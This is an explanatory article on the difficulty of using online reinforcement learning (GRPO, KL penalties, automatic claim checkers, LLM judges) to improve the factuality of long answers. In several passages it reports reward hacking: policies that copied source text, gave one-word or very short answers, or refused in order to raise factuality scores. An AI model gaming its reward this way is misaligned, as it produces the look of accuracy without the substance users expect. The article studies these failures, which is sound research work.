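# Why online reinforcement learning is hard to apply to the factuality of long answers

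## Online reinforcement learning and the factuality of long answers

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its actions numerical scores and making actions with high scores more likely. For a language model, the action is writing an answer to a prompt. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and a scoring procedure rates them to determine the next update to the model. Developers have used this method with great success in mathematics and programming, where a short program can check whether an answer is right.

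Factuality is a harder target because online training needs a score for every answer, and nobody has a way to score the factuality of long answers that is both inexpensive and accurate. A model asked for a biography or an account of a disease writes several paragraphs containing dozens of separate statements, some true and some false. Researchers call the false statements hallucinations, and they call the factual accuracy of such an answer long-form factuality. Nearly all the published attempts use models of 4 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, so their results may not carry over to larger models.

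### One training step

The model under training is the policy, and an answer that the policy writes during training is a rollout. Most of the online work on factuality uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. A step begins with a prompt. The policy writes several rollouts to it, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, the reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's own. What remains is the rollout's advantage:

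Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)

Suppose four rollouts earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Advantage divided by the standard deviation (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.18 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.39 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.57 |

The update changes the policy's parameters to make the text of rollouts 1 and 2 more probable and the text of rollout 4 less probable, in proportion to each rollout's advantage. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the policy. Then the trainer draws another prompt, and the updated policy writes the next rollouts.

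Two features of this calculation matter for long answers. First, the advantages depend only on differences between rewards within the group, so adding 0.2 to all four rewards would not change them, and if all four rewards were equal, the policy would learn nothing from them. Second, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a true sentence in rollout 4 loses probability along with the false ones around it.

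Proximal Policy Optimization, the older standard method, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves the memory and compute this takes by using the group average instead. In its original form, it also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, as in the last column of the table, and divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected to both divisions in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The first gives extra weight to prompts whose rollouts earn nearly the same reward. The second spreads the penalty for a bad answer over its tokens, so a long bad answer is penalized less per token than a short one. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both.

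The objection to dividing by the standard deviation is stronger when rewards are graded than when they are pass or fail. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups of rollouts, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The rollouts in the first group really differ in quality and those in the second almost don't, but after the division both groups have the same advantages, about −1.2, 0 and +1.2. In factuality training, the choice of whether to divide has varied with the type of reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use a graded reward and subtract only the mean, while Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a reward of 0 or 1 and also divide by the standard deviation.

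Nothing so far keeps the policy close to ordinary, useful prose. If some odd kind of text happens to earn high rewards, training will move toward it. Most recipes therefore charge the policy for moving away from the original model. This charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the version that Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, set out, training maximises the average of

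r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the rollout, π(y|x) is the rollout's probability under the current policy, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If each token in a 500-token rollout is 10% more probable under the current policy than under the original model, the logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is about 48. With β at 0.001, the penalty is about 0.05, half the gap between rollouts 2 and 3 in the table.

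How much the penalty matters depends on the scorer. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model (a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer) is accurate only on text like its training data, so its scores become unreliable when the policy starts to produce different text. A fixed rule that compares a number with the correct one doesn't have this problem, so they set β to zero. A scorer that relies on language models to check facts seems more like a reward model than a fixed rule, and both factuality recipes above keep the penalty.

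### Why mathematics and code fit the loop

The training of DeepSeek-R1, a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows how simple the scoring can be. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned from rule-based scoring alone. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared that answer with the known solution. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code against prepared test cases. The scoring ignored the intermediate reasoning, apart from a small format requirement. During training, the model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

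Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million scored answers. A check that takes almost no compute can run that often. It must also be hard to exploit, because a policy trained on millions of scores will learn to produce whatever the scorer wrongly rewards. This is called reward hacking, where the reward goes up without the achievement it was meant to measure. DeepSeek-AI gave reward hacking as the reason for not using learned reward models on the reasoning tasks.

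For everything else, DeepSeek-AI had no rule to apply. The full DeepSeek-R1 also learned from general prompts, using a reward model for helpfulness that the company built from 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by another of its language models. The company used this reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer exposure risked reward hacking. An open question about a person or an event belongs with these general prompts. The reward model scored how useful and relevant the answer looked, and no part of the training checked the answer's facts.

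### Measuring the facts in a long answer

What would a factual score measure? Tian and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "Write a biography of Yo-Yo Ma". Their sample answer says that he was born in Paris in 1951, calls him a flutist, has him performing at the Sydney Opera House, and mentions his work with "violinist" Lang Lang. A language model can split such a text into claims, short statements that a checker can verify one at a time:

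| Claim | Does the evidence back it? |
|---|---|
| Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951 | No (1955) |
| Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris | Yes |
| Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute | No (the cello) |
| Yo-Yo Ma has performed at the Sydney Opera House | Yes, let us suppose |
| Lang Lang is a violinist | No (a pianist) |

A claim is supported if the retrieved evidence backs it. A supported claim can still be false, because the evidence may be wrong or the search may have missed the right page.

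Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims, here 2/5 or 0.4. The hallucination rate is one minus precision, here 0.6. The detail level is the number of supported claims, here 2. Factual recall is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that appear in the actual answer. If an editor had listed ten essential facts for a short biography of Ma, including his instrument, his year of birth and his birthplace, the answer above would cover only the birthplace, and its recall would be 0.1. The concert in Sydney raises precision and detail but doesn't raise recall unless the editor put it on the list.

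The measures can rank answers in opposite orders. "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris" has a precision of 1, a detail level of 1 and a recall of 0.1. A full page with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8, though almost any reader would prefer the page.

Nobody has the editor's list for an arbitrary question, so researchers approximate recall or leave it out. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of supported claims by a fixed budget K and caps the result at 1. For biographies, it sets K at 20, the median number of claims in an earlier pool of answers. The answer above would score 2/20, and Sydney would count as much as Paris. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues consider such a constant too arbitrary, partly because recall can exceed 1 without the cap, and report the detail level instead. Neither measure shows whether the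 supported claims include the important ones.

### Checking once, before training

The first efforts to train for long-form factuality used offline preference training, in which developers collect pairs of answers and decide which of the two is better before training begins, so all the fact-checking is done before the first update. The usual algorithm is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For each pair, it raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the original model's probabilities. DPO is derived from the same objective as above, reward minus KL penalty, but it needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers during training.

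That was attractive because checking was slow and expensive. Tian and colleagues cite a report that professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes for one model-written biography, and that labels for 505 of them cost about $2,000. Their method, FactTune, replaced the fact-checkers with software. A model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 people. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, a smaller model checked them against Wikipedia, and the share of supported claims became the biography's score. This scoring method, FActScore, was then the standard metric for biographies. Every pair of biographies of the same person became a training example, with the higher-scoring biography marked as preferred. The 2,960 checked biographies yielded up to 13,320 pairs. At nine minutes per biography, human fact-checkers would have needed about 440 hours.

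On biographies of people outside the training set, Meta's open model Llama-2, at 7 billion parameters, reached a precision of 0.895 after FactTune, compared with 0.701 after ordinary fine-tuning. Supported claims per biography rose from 12.2 to 17.1 while unsupported ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0, so the model had not just learned to say less. Hired readers also found a large gain in a related model, Llama-1, from 0.582 to 0.846, which makes it unlikely that the improvement was an artefact of the metric. The evidence is still narrow because it covers only one size of model, trained and tested separately on biographies and on medical questions, all about subjects with a Wikipedia page.

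In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to general instructions and to Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters. Theirs is one of the few experiments in this field on a model of that size. They first measured how the usual training affects factual precision. When the raw model wrote biographies after seeing a few examples, its precision was 53.1%. Fine-tuning on answers by human writers lowered it to 44.7%, and preference training for helpfulness lowered it to 42.3%. Supported claims per biography rose from 15.3 to 24.6, but unsupported claims rose more, from 13.5 to 35.0.

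FLAME changes both stages. It asks a model which instructions call for facts, and for those it fine-tunes on the model's own answers in place of the human ones. In the preference stage it adds pairs that set the most precise of several sampled answers against the least precise, and it discards a pair if the two differ much in how well they follow the instruction. Precision on biographies came out at 47.9%, against 42.3% for the usual training, with slightly more supported claims. An automatic judge preferred the FLAME model's answers to those of the conventionally trained model 51.2% of the time, which Lin and colleagues took as proof that helpfulness had not suffered. (Amatya and colleagues, rebuilding the method with substitute components, recovered the gain in precision but not this second result.)

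### The case for fresh rollouts

Fixed preference pairs become outdated during training because they record the mistakes of the model that wrote them, while the policy's writing changes. If the original model tended to attribute the wrong instrument to people, training on the pairs will keep penalizing that error long after it has gone, but won't penalize a new habit, such as vague praise, that training introduced. Amatya and colleagues make this point about FLAME, whose preference data stay the same while the policy changes. FactAlign, a 2024 method that they also reran, partly addresses the problem by drawing new samples from the policy at intervals.

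*DeepSeekMath* offers a cleaner comparison in mathematics, between two versions of a simple procedure that trains a model on its own correct answers. The offline version took all its answers from the initial model, while the online version took them from the current policy. The two did about equally well early in training, as expected while the policy still resembles the initial model, but the online version later did clearly better. The model had 1.3 billion parameters and every answer could be checked reliably, and neither condition holds for long-form factuality.

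The other argument is that training a model on text more accurate than it can write unaided can make it less accurate. In a pilot study with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, Lin and colleagues let the model consult retrieved documents while it wrote biographies, and precision rose from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the model to write such biographies without the documents. Fine-tuning on the document-aided biographies gave a precision of 35.7%, against 37.9% for fine-tuning on the model's own unaided ones. DPO on pairs in which a document-aided biography was preferred to an unaided one lowered precision much further, to 23.5%, with 35 unsupported claims per biography, whereas pairs made only from the model's unaided writing raised it to 41.6%. The likely explanation is that the document-aided biographies contained facts the model did not know, so it learned to assert such things whether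 or not it knew them.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, isolated the effect with short questions. They counted a fact as unknown to PaLM 2-S, a Google model, if it never gave the right answer in 170 attempts under varied prompts, and they then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model picked up the unknown facts much more slowly. As it did pick them up, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in a straight line:

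accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

with both quantities as shares of the training set. In the extreme case, where every training example was unknown and training went on until the model had memorised all of them, accuracy on questions that it had previously answered without fail was 55.8%. Had training stopped early, before most of the unknown facts had sunk in, the figure would have been 95.6%. So early stopping avoids much of the harm, and so does removing the unknown facts. On the mechanism, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points to earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

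These results strongly support training a model on its own text. They give weaker support for online training specifically, because FactTune and the factual part of FLAME already used the model's own answers, sampled once at the start. Online training keeps sampling new answers, so the text matches the model throughout the run. This may matter little for factuality, since Amatya and colleagues later found that the two approaches performed similarly on a common benchmark with an 8-billion-parameter model.

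### The reasoning models of 2025

By 2025, reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, had made online reinforcement learning the centre of attention. In a paper first circulated that year, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested two of these models on long factual questions, and the results gave the matter some urgency. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B, in each case pairing the reasoning model with one from the same developer that did not produce long reasoning. The six benchmarks included biographies, requests from real users and prompts chosen for their difficulty. They measured precision and detail with VeriScore, a metric that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and searches the web for each. For the win rate, GPT-4o judged how often the reasoning model's answer was better than its counterpart's.

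| Model | Factual precision (%) | Detail level | Win rate over counterpart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0 | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7 | 27.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 51.4 | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3 | 27.3 | 68.0 |

Precision was about 10 points lower for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 points lower for QwQ-32B than for their non-reasoning counterparts, and both reasoning models did worse on all six benchmarks. QwQ-32B gave more supported claims than its counterpart, while DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer. The judge still preferred both reasoning models, QwQ-32B by a wide margin, so a developer who tracked only the win rate would have thought the models had improved.

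Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in the rewards, which had concentrated on mathematics and code and not on factuality. The comparison cannot establish this, because DeepSeek-R1 also went through several rounds of fine-tuning and started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, so the two models differ in much more than one way. The sample is also small, with only two pairs of models, and the figures date from early 2025, so they don't cover the reasoning models that followed. But the suspicion could be tested. If reinforcement learning had improved what it rewarded and neglected the rest, one could keep the same training loop and reward factuality.

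## Why a long answer has no answer key

To reward factuality in online reinforcement learning, a trainer needs something that can score it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues argue that long answers lack the kind of scorer that worked so well in mathematics and code. Their argument has four premises.

1. Online training needs a score for every answer the policy writes.
2. The score has to go on tracking the truth while training pushes the policy to raise it.
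3. In mathematics and code, matching a known answer or running the program meets both demands.
4. An open-ended factual answer offers nothing to match and nothing to run.

The first premise holds for GRPO almost by definition, since a rollout without a score has no advantage. But it requires less than it seems to, because a scorer does no harm if it scores every rollout to a prompt too low by the same amount. A trainer could also replace the full check with a reward model that takes fewer resources to run, but the reward model would have to learn from answers somebody had already checked.

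The second premise matters more. Random errors in a score mostly cancel over many updates, but systematic errors don't, and a scorer can have systematic errors and still look excellent before training. Suppose a checker correctly judges 95% of the claims in ordinary answers, and most of its mistakes come from accepting almost any claim about obscure people. If ordinary answers rarely mention such people, the flaw barely lowers its measured accuracy. But the flaw will affect more and more of the scores once the policy starts to earn reward from it. The checker therefore needs to be accurate on text the policy hasn't written yet, and nobody can measure that in advance.

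The third premise is too strong. A program can pass every prepared test and still contain a bug, and a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. A mathematical proof has no final answer to compare with a key. DeepSeek had a large supply of problems that were easy to check, and the check failed rarely enough to remain useful over millions of uses. Some factual questions are also easy to check, such as "In which year was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and several groups train on those instead of on long answers.

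*Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point as the fourth premise, but about rewards in general. Many standard rewards assume one correct target and an exact match with it, an assumption that does not hold for long answers. Long answers also lack the other things an answer key provides.

### What is missing

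Two good biographies of Yo-Yo Ma may share half their facts but hardly any sentences. If a trainer compared each rollout with one reference biography, the policy would lose reward for stating any correct fact that the reference omits.

Measuring recall requires a list of relevant facts, which is missing too, and precision alone can't tell a good answer from a misleading one. Suppose an answer to "What is thalidomide?" says that it is a sedative, that a West German company began selling it in 1957, and that doctors recommended it for morning sickness. Every claim is true, so factual precision is 1, but the answer leaves out that the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Checking the claims one by one can't catch this, because the missing fact isn't among them. Setting a fixed number K of expected claims doesn't help, and the result depends on K. When Amatya and colleagues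 took K from a different pool of models, the combined precision-and-recall score of identical answers changed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rubric can restore part of the list if someone writes one for each question.

Finally, some claims have no agreed truth value. Historians disagree on whether Genghis Khan was born in 1155, 1162 or 1167. If the rollouts in a group give different years, their rewards will depend on which page the search returns. The best answer is a different claim, that the date is uncertain. "Sweden is not a member of NATO" was true until March 2024, and many older pages still support it. "Yo-Yo Ma is an influential cellist" is even harder to judge, because no evidence settles how much influence is enough. VeriScore avoids such statements by extracting only claims that a search could verify, so a policy can call anyone influential without being penalized.

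Careful human checkers also disagree. Two members of Amatya's team independently labelled the same 300 claims and gave the same label to 78% of them, which is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Some of the disagreement probably comes from poor extraction rather than real disputes, but those claims still have to be scored to compute a reward.

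### "The web is the answer key"

VeriScore checks claims by automatically searching for evidence, which often works for well-documented subjects. But if the search finds no support for a true claim, VeriScore gives it the same label as an invented one. The checker can also misread the evidence it finds.

Factuality scores depend heavily on the source used to check the claims. Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims by web search, then rechecked them against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that write long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. The article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. Some of the others may have been errors that the web check missed, but an encyclopedia article also leaves out many true things about a person.

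More pages would fill these gaps but also bring in more contradictions. With enough pages, a checker can find support for all three of Genghis Khan's birth years. To deal with this, Wang, Ren and colleagues check each piece of information across several sources. That should catch an error on a single page, but it should help less with an outdated fact that most pages repeat.

### "A language model can judge the truth"

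An LLM judge that works from memory would be fast and inexpensive to run because it needs no search. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reject it because even the best models hallucinate, and a judge that has a fact wrong can't correct an answer that makes the same mistake.

A panel of several judges would help if their errors were independent. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, tested this with three small models, of 7, 8 and 12 billion parameters. They took true claims from a fact-checking dataset and corrupted them by changing a number or swapping a name for a plausible alternative. Then they compared how often all three judges accepted a false claim with how often that should happen by coincidence:

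lift = (share of false claims that all three accept) / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares that each judge accepts on its own. If each judge accepted 30% of the false claims independently, all three would accept 2.7% of them. The measured lift was 3.13 for changed numbers, which would turn 2.7% into about 8.5%, and 18.13 for swapped names. When the same judges received a trusted reference text with each claim, they never unanimously accepted a false one. Zhou and Lin call this a best case, since their references were correct by construction.

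Searching only when the judges disagree reduces the number of searches, but it misses the errors that the judges share. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a related rule, which accepts a single judge's verdict when that judge is confident, and proves a limit on the error rate. The rule may still be vulnerable in training, because a confidence threshold set beforehand may not suit the policy's answers after the policy has changed.

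*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern between a judge and the model it grades. The judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer. As a result, it overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. In factuality training, the policy is usually much smaller than the judge, so the judge would normally overrate it.

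Giving the judge a reference helps, but less reliably than Zhou and Lin's result suggests. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers to short questions with conflicting ones and found that judges, even large ones, often relied on what they had learned in training rather than on the reference. These conflicts were artificial, but a recent change in the facts would create a real one. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added more and more factual errors to texts to test whether scores fell accordingly. The scores from LLM judges reflected the added errors less reliably than those from other methods, even though the judges had a reference.

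An LLM judge can also favor style over accuracy. GPT-4o, for instance, preferred both reasoning models' answers despite their lower precision. A judge that favors full, confident prose will reward a policy for adding details, any of which may be wrong.

### "Checking is easier than writing"

In mathematics, checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Anyone can substitute a solution back into an equation, however long it took to find. If the same held for facts, a model could supervise its own writing. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) points out that facts are different in kind. Without evidence, checking a fact means recognising it, and recognising a fact differs from recalling it roughly as a multiple-choice question differs from an open one.

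Researchers fine-tuned eight open models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. With too little exposure they could do neither, and with enough exposure most could do both, so checking was easier than producing only at intermediate levels of exposure. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same stages on real data. Both abilities became reliable earlier for stock-index prices, which are widely written about, than for basketball scores, and never became fully reliable for lottery numbers from any year between 2002 and 2024. A policy is most likely to invent things about thinly documented subjects, where a judge working from memory is least useful.

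Raw accuracy can hide this. If 10% of the claims are false, a checker that accepts everything is right 90% of the time and tells the trainer nothing. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best constant guess:

useful accuracy = accuracy − max(α, 1 − α)

where α is the share of false candidates. As the policy improves and α shrinks towards zero, the checker has to become more accurate merely to stay useful.

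They also replaced some of the invented facts with new versions and trained the models on those. The models gave the new answer when asked a question, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. A judge with this flaw would pass a biography that names last year's prime minister as readily as one that names this year's. The new training text included no statement that the old facts no longer held, and real news often omits this too.

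Checking is easy once a judge has the right passage, as Zhou and Lin's judges did, but for an open question someone still has to find that passage.

### "Train on short questions and let the habit carry over"

Short questions do have an answer key. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, 0 for a wrong one, 0.1 for a refusal and −0.2 for a broken format. If the policy's chance of being right is p, the average reward for answering is p, so answering is better than refusing whenever p is above 0.1. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reran, gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. On that part of its reward, the average for answering is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so answering is better than declining only when p is above two-thirds.

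With such rewards, a model first learns when to decline to answer. In experiments by Wang, Yang and colleagues with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the hallucination rate on SimpleQA, a set of hard short questions, fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. The model was so unlikely to answer these questions correctly that refusing earned more reward on average. On the easier TriviaQA, correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

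Wang, Yang and colleagues think the caution carries over to long answers, because the trained model refused about 30% of the biography prompts in FActScore. But they had also trained it on long answers, so the refusals could have come directly from the long-form reward. Taken literally, their grading instructions don't require support for a disclaimer, so "I don't know" would pass the factual test and lose at most 0.2 for being uninformative.

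Another of their tests suggests that learned refusal is brittle even on short questions. Only half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed this instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

Amatya and colleagues tested transfer more directly, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and smaller training budgets than the original methods used. After training with KnowRL, the model's biographies had a precision of 28.1%, compared with 35.1% before this training, and contained slightly more claims. After training with FAITH, which also learns from short gold answers, the model wrote an average of 0.6 claims per biography. FAITH's reward counts a prediction as correct if it appears anywhere in the gold answer, so the safest prediction is a single word.

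Short-answer accuracy may also fail to carry over because a model can know a fact and still get it wrong in the middle of a paragraph, a mistake that never comes up in training on short questions. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters the same 3,000 questions twice, once alone and once in groups of five that called for a longer answer. Almost all the models did better when the questions came alone. Within the longer answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Errors also clustered, and after three wrong facts in a row the next was right only 24% of the time. Some of that clustering may come from obscure topics on which a model gets everything wrong, but this doesn't explain the gap between the two formats, since both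 asked for the same facts.

Evidence for transfer from long answers to short ones is more encouraging. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to search and write reports. Its reinforcement learning used only long-form prompts, yet the model's average score on three short-answer benchmarks rose by 3.3 points. However, the model had practised short questions in earlier fine-tuning, and it could look things up.

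### When the source text comes with the question

The argument is much weaker when the trainer has an authoritative text to grade the answer against. A judge can then read the text to check whether the answer is faithful to it. The text also limits what a complete answer could contain and determines, for grading purposes, whether each claim is true.

Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KuaFu*, show how well online training can do under these conditions. Their system at Tencent answers questions about a user's history of clicks, views and reading. The policy, a model of about 4 billion parameters, sees a compressed version of the history, while the reward model compares each answer with the original text:

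reward = completeness bonus − 0.45 × fabrication − 0.24 × wrong date − 0.24 × faulty logic − 0.07 × missed detection

Each error term is 1 if the answer contains that error and 0 otherwise. A missed detection occurs when the answer says the history contains no such item, but it does. Nobody could score that error reliably on the open web, because they would have to know everything there is to find.

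On 1,000 test questions, the share of answers with a fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and fully correct answers rose from 56% to 90%. Completeness barely changed, so the policy did not reduce fabrication by saying less. Missed detections rose by 1.5 points, which is unsurprising given the weights. If the policy assigns probability p to an item being in the history, mentioning it has an expected penalty of 0.45 × (1 − p) and denying it has one of 0.07 × p. Leaving the completeness bonus aside, the policy should therefore mention the item only when p is above about 0.87. Human raters measured a drop in fabrication of 28.4 points, close to the 29.0 from the automatic judge. The behaviour logs are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the same data.

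Wang, Yang and colleagues try to extend this advantage to questions whose source the policy cannot see. In one part of their training set, the policy receives a web text of 32,000 to 80,000 characters and a question about it. In another, a language model reads the documents behind a TriviaQA question and writes an open-ended question that they can answer in full. The judge sees these documents, but the policy does not. In effect, the documents serve as an answer key chosen before the question is written. The drawback is that a true statement missing from the documents counts as unsupported, because the judge is instructed not to use outside knowledge.

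Both kinds of long answer earn the same reward:

reward = (1 if every claim is supported, otherwise 0) − 0.2 × format penalty − 0.2 × density penalty

An answer passes only if every claim in it is supported, which favours short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 5 claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time. The density penalty, which runs from 0 for a detailed answer to 1 for a sparse one, does not remove this advantage. Even with the full penalty, the short answer has a higher average reward, 0.57 against 0.36.

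The trained models wrote less. The table below gives the results for Qwen3-4B with the version of the method that Wang, Yang and colleagues preferred. The last column multiplies claims per answer by the supported share.

| Benchmark | Claims per answer | Supported share (%) | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (source supplied) | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6 → 93.1 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
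| LongFact (no source) | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9 → 97.3 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| FActScore (no source) | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7 → 75.7 | 4.8 → 6.1 |

The answers had more supported facts than before only on biographies. On the benchmark with a supplied source, where checking is easiest, they lost almost half of their supported facts.

Even when a model's answers can be checked reliably against a supplied text, the model has easy ways to raise its score. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 9-billion-parameter model for the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported. A sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to pass this check, and the sentences the model wrote itself failed 3.7 times as often as copied ones.

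| Training | Reward | Copied text (%) | Words per answer | Refusals (%) | Expected answers found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO nearly reached the maximum reward with 14-word answers, most of them copied. The KL penalty kept copying low, but refusals more than doubled. With a penalty on copying, the model refused to answer most questions.

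Pham and colleagues did better by scoring sentences separately. They reward a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate of these self-written sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. The method requires the passages, and its answers are only as accurate as they are. For example, an answer faithful to passages from before March 2024 will incorrectly place Sweden outside NATO.

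## How automatic claim checking works and how often it is wrong

When no source text comes with the question, the checker has to find its own evidence. Most automatic checkers follow the same steps. They split the answer into claims, search for evidence on each claim, have a language model judge the claim against that evidence, and turn the verdicts into a score. Take an invented answer about an engineer:

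> Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish engineer who designed the Norrvik Bridge in 1931. It opened two years later and was then the longest bridge in the county. She had trained in Stockholm. Her best work is a love letter to steel.

VeriScore would process it roughly as follows. The last column gives the truth, which the checker never sees.

| Claim | What the search returns | Verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
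| Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish engineer | A museum page calls her a Swedish engineer | Supported | True |
| Marta Lindqvist designed the Norrvik Bridge in 1931 | The same page dates the design to 1929 | Unsupported | False |
| The Norrvik Bridge opened in 1933 | A local newspaper describes the opening in 1933 | Supported | True |
| The Norrvik Bridge was the longest bridge in its county when it opened | Several pages give its length, but none compares it with other bridges | Unsupported | True |
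| Marta Lindqvist trained in Stockholm | No page mentions her training | Unsupported | True |

The search results support two of the five claims, so the measured factual precision is 40%, although four of the five claims are true. The judge read all its evidence correctly, but the search found too little about the other two true claims to support them.

### Splitting the answer into claims

*FActScore* (2023) introduced scoring single pieces of information, or atomic facts, because a sentence can be partly right and partly wrong, as with the one about Lindqvist and the date of her design. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists three assumptions behind it: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. These assumptions are reasonable for a short biography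 checked against Wikipedia, but much less so for an explanation of why a war began.

*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes two problems with using FActScore's claim extraction on other kinds of text. First, FActScore leaves pronouns in place, as in "His notable film credits include The Game," which it extracted from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. The pronoun does little harm when the checker already has Flaherty's Wikipedia article, but it makes the claim a poor web search query. Second, FActScore extracts everything. It would turn the love letter to steel into a claim, find no evidence for it, and lower the score of an answer whose facts were correct.

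SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an attempt to make the method work beyond biographies. After extraction, a language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, turning "It opened two years later" into "The Norrvik Bridge opened in 1933". Another step removes claims that aren't relevant enough to check. SAFE also searches Google instead of Wikipedia. *FactAlign* (2024) uses the rewriting step in its checker but searches Wikipedia, because that costs less and gives the developers full control over the evidence.

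Song and colleagues object that SAFE still uses FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged, that its extra steps are slow and expensive, and that its relevance step discards checkable claims. VeriScore therefore tries to extract only verifiable claims from the start. The model works through the answer one sentence at a time and is given up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, which is usually enough to work out what a pronoun refers to. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with details such as time and place that identify it. Advice, fiction and opinions produce no claims. In a test on GPT-4's writing, this method extracted 2.31 claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books and only 0.03 from short stories.

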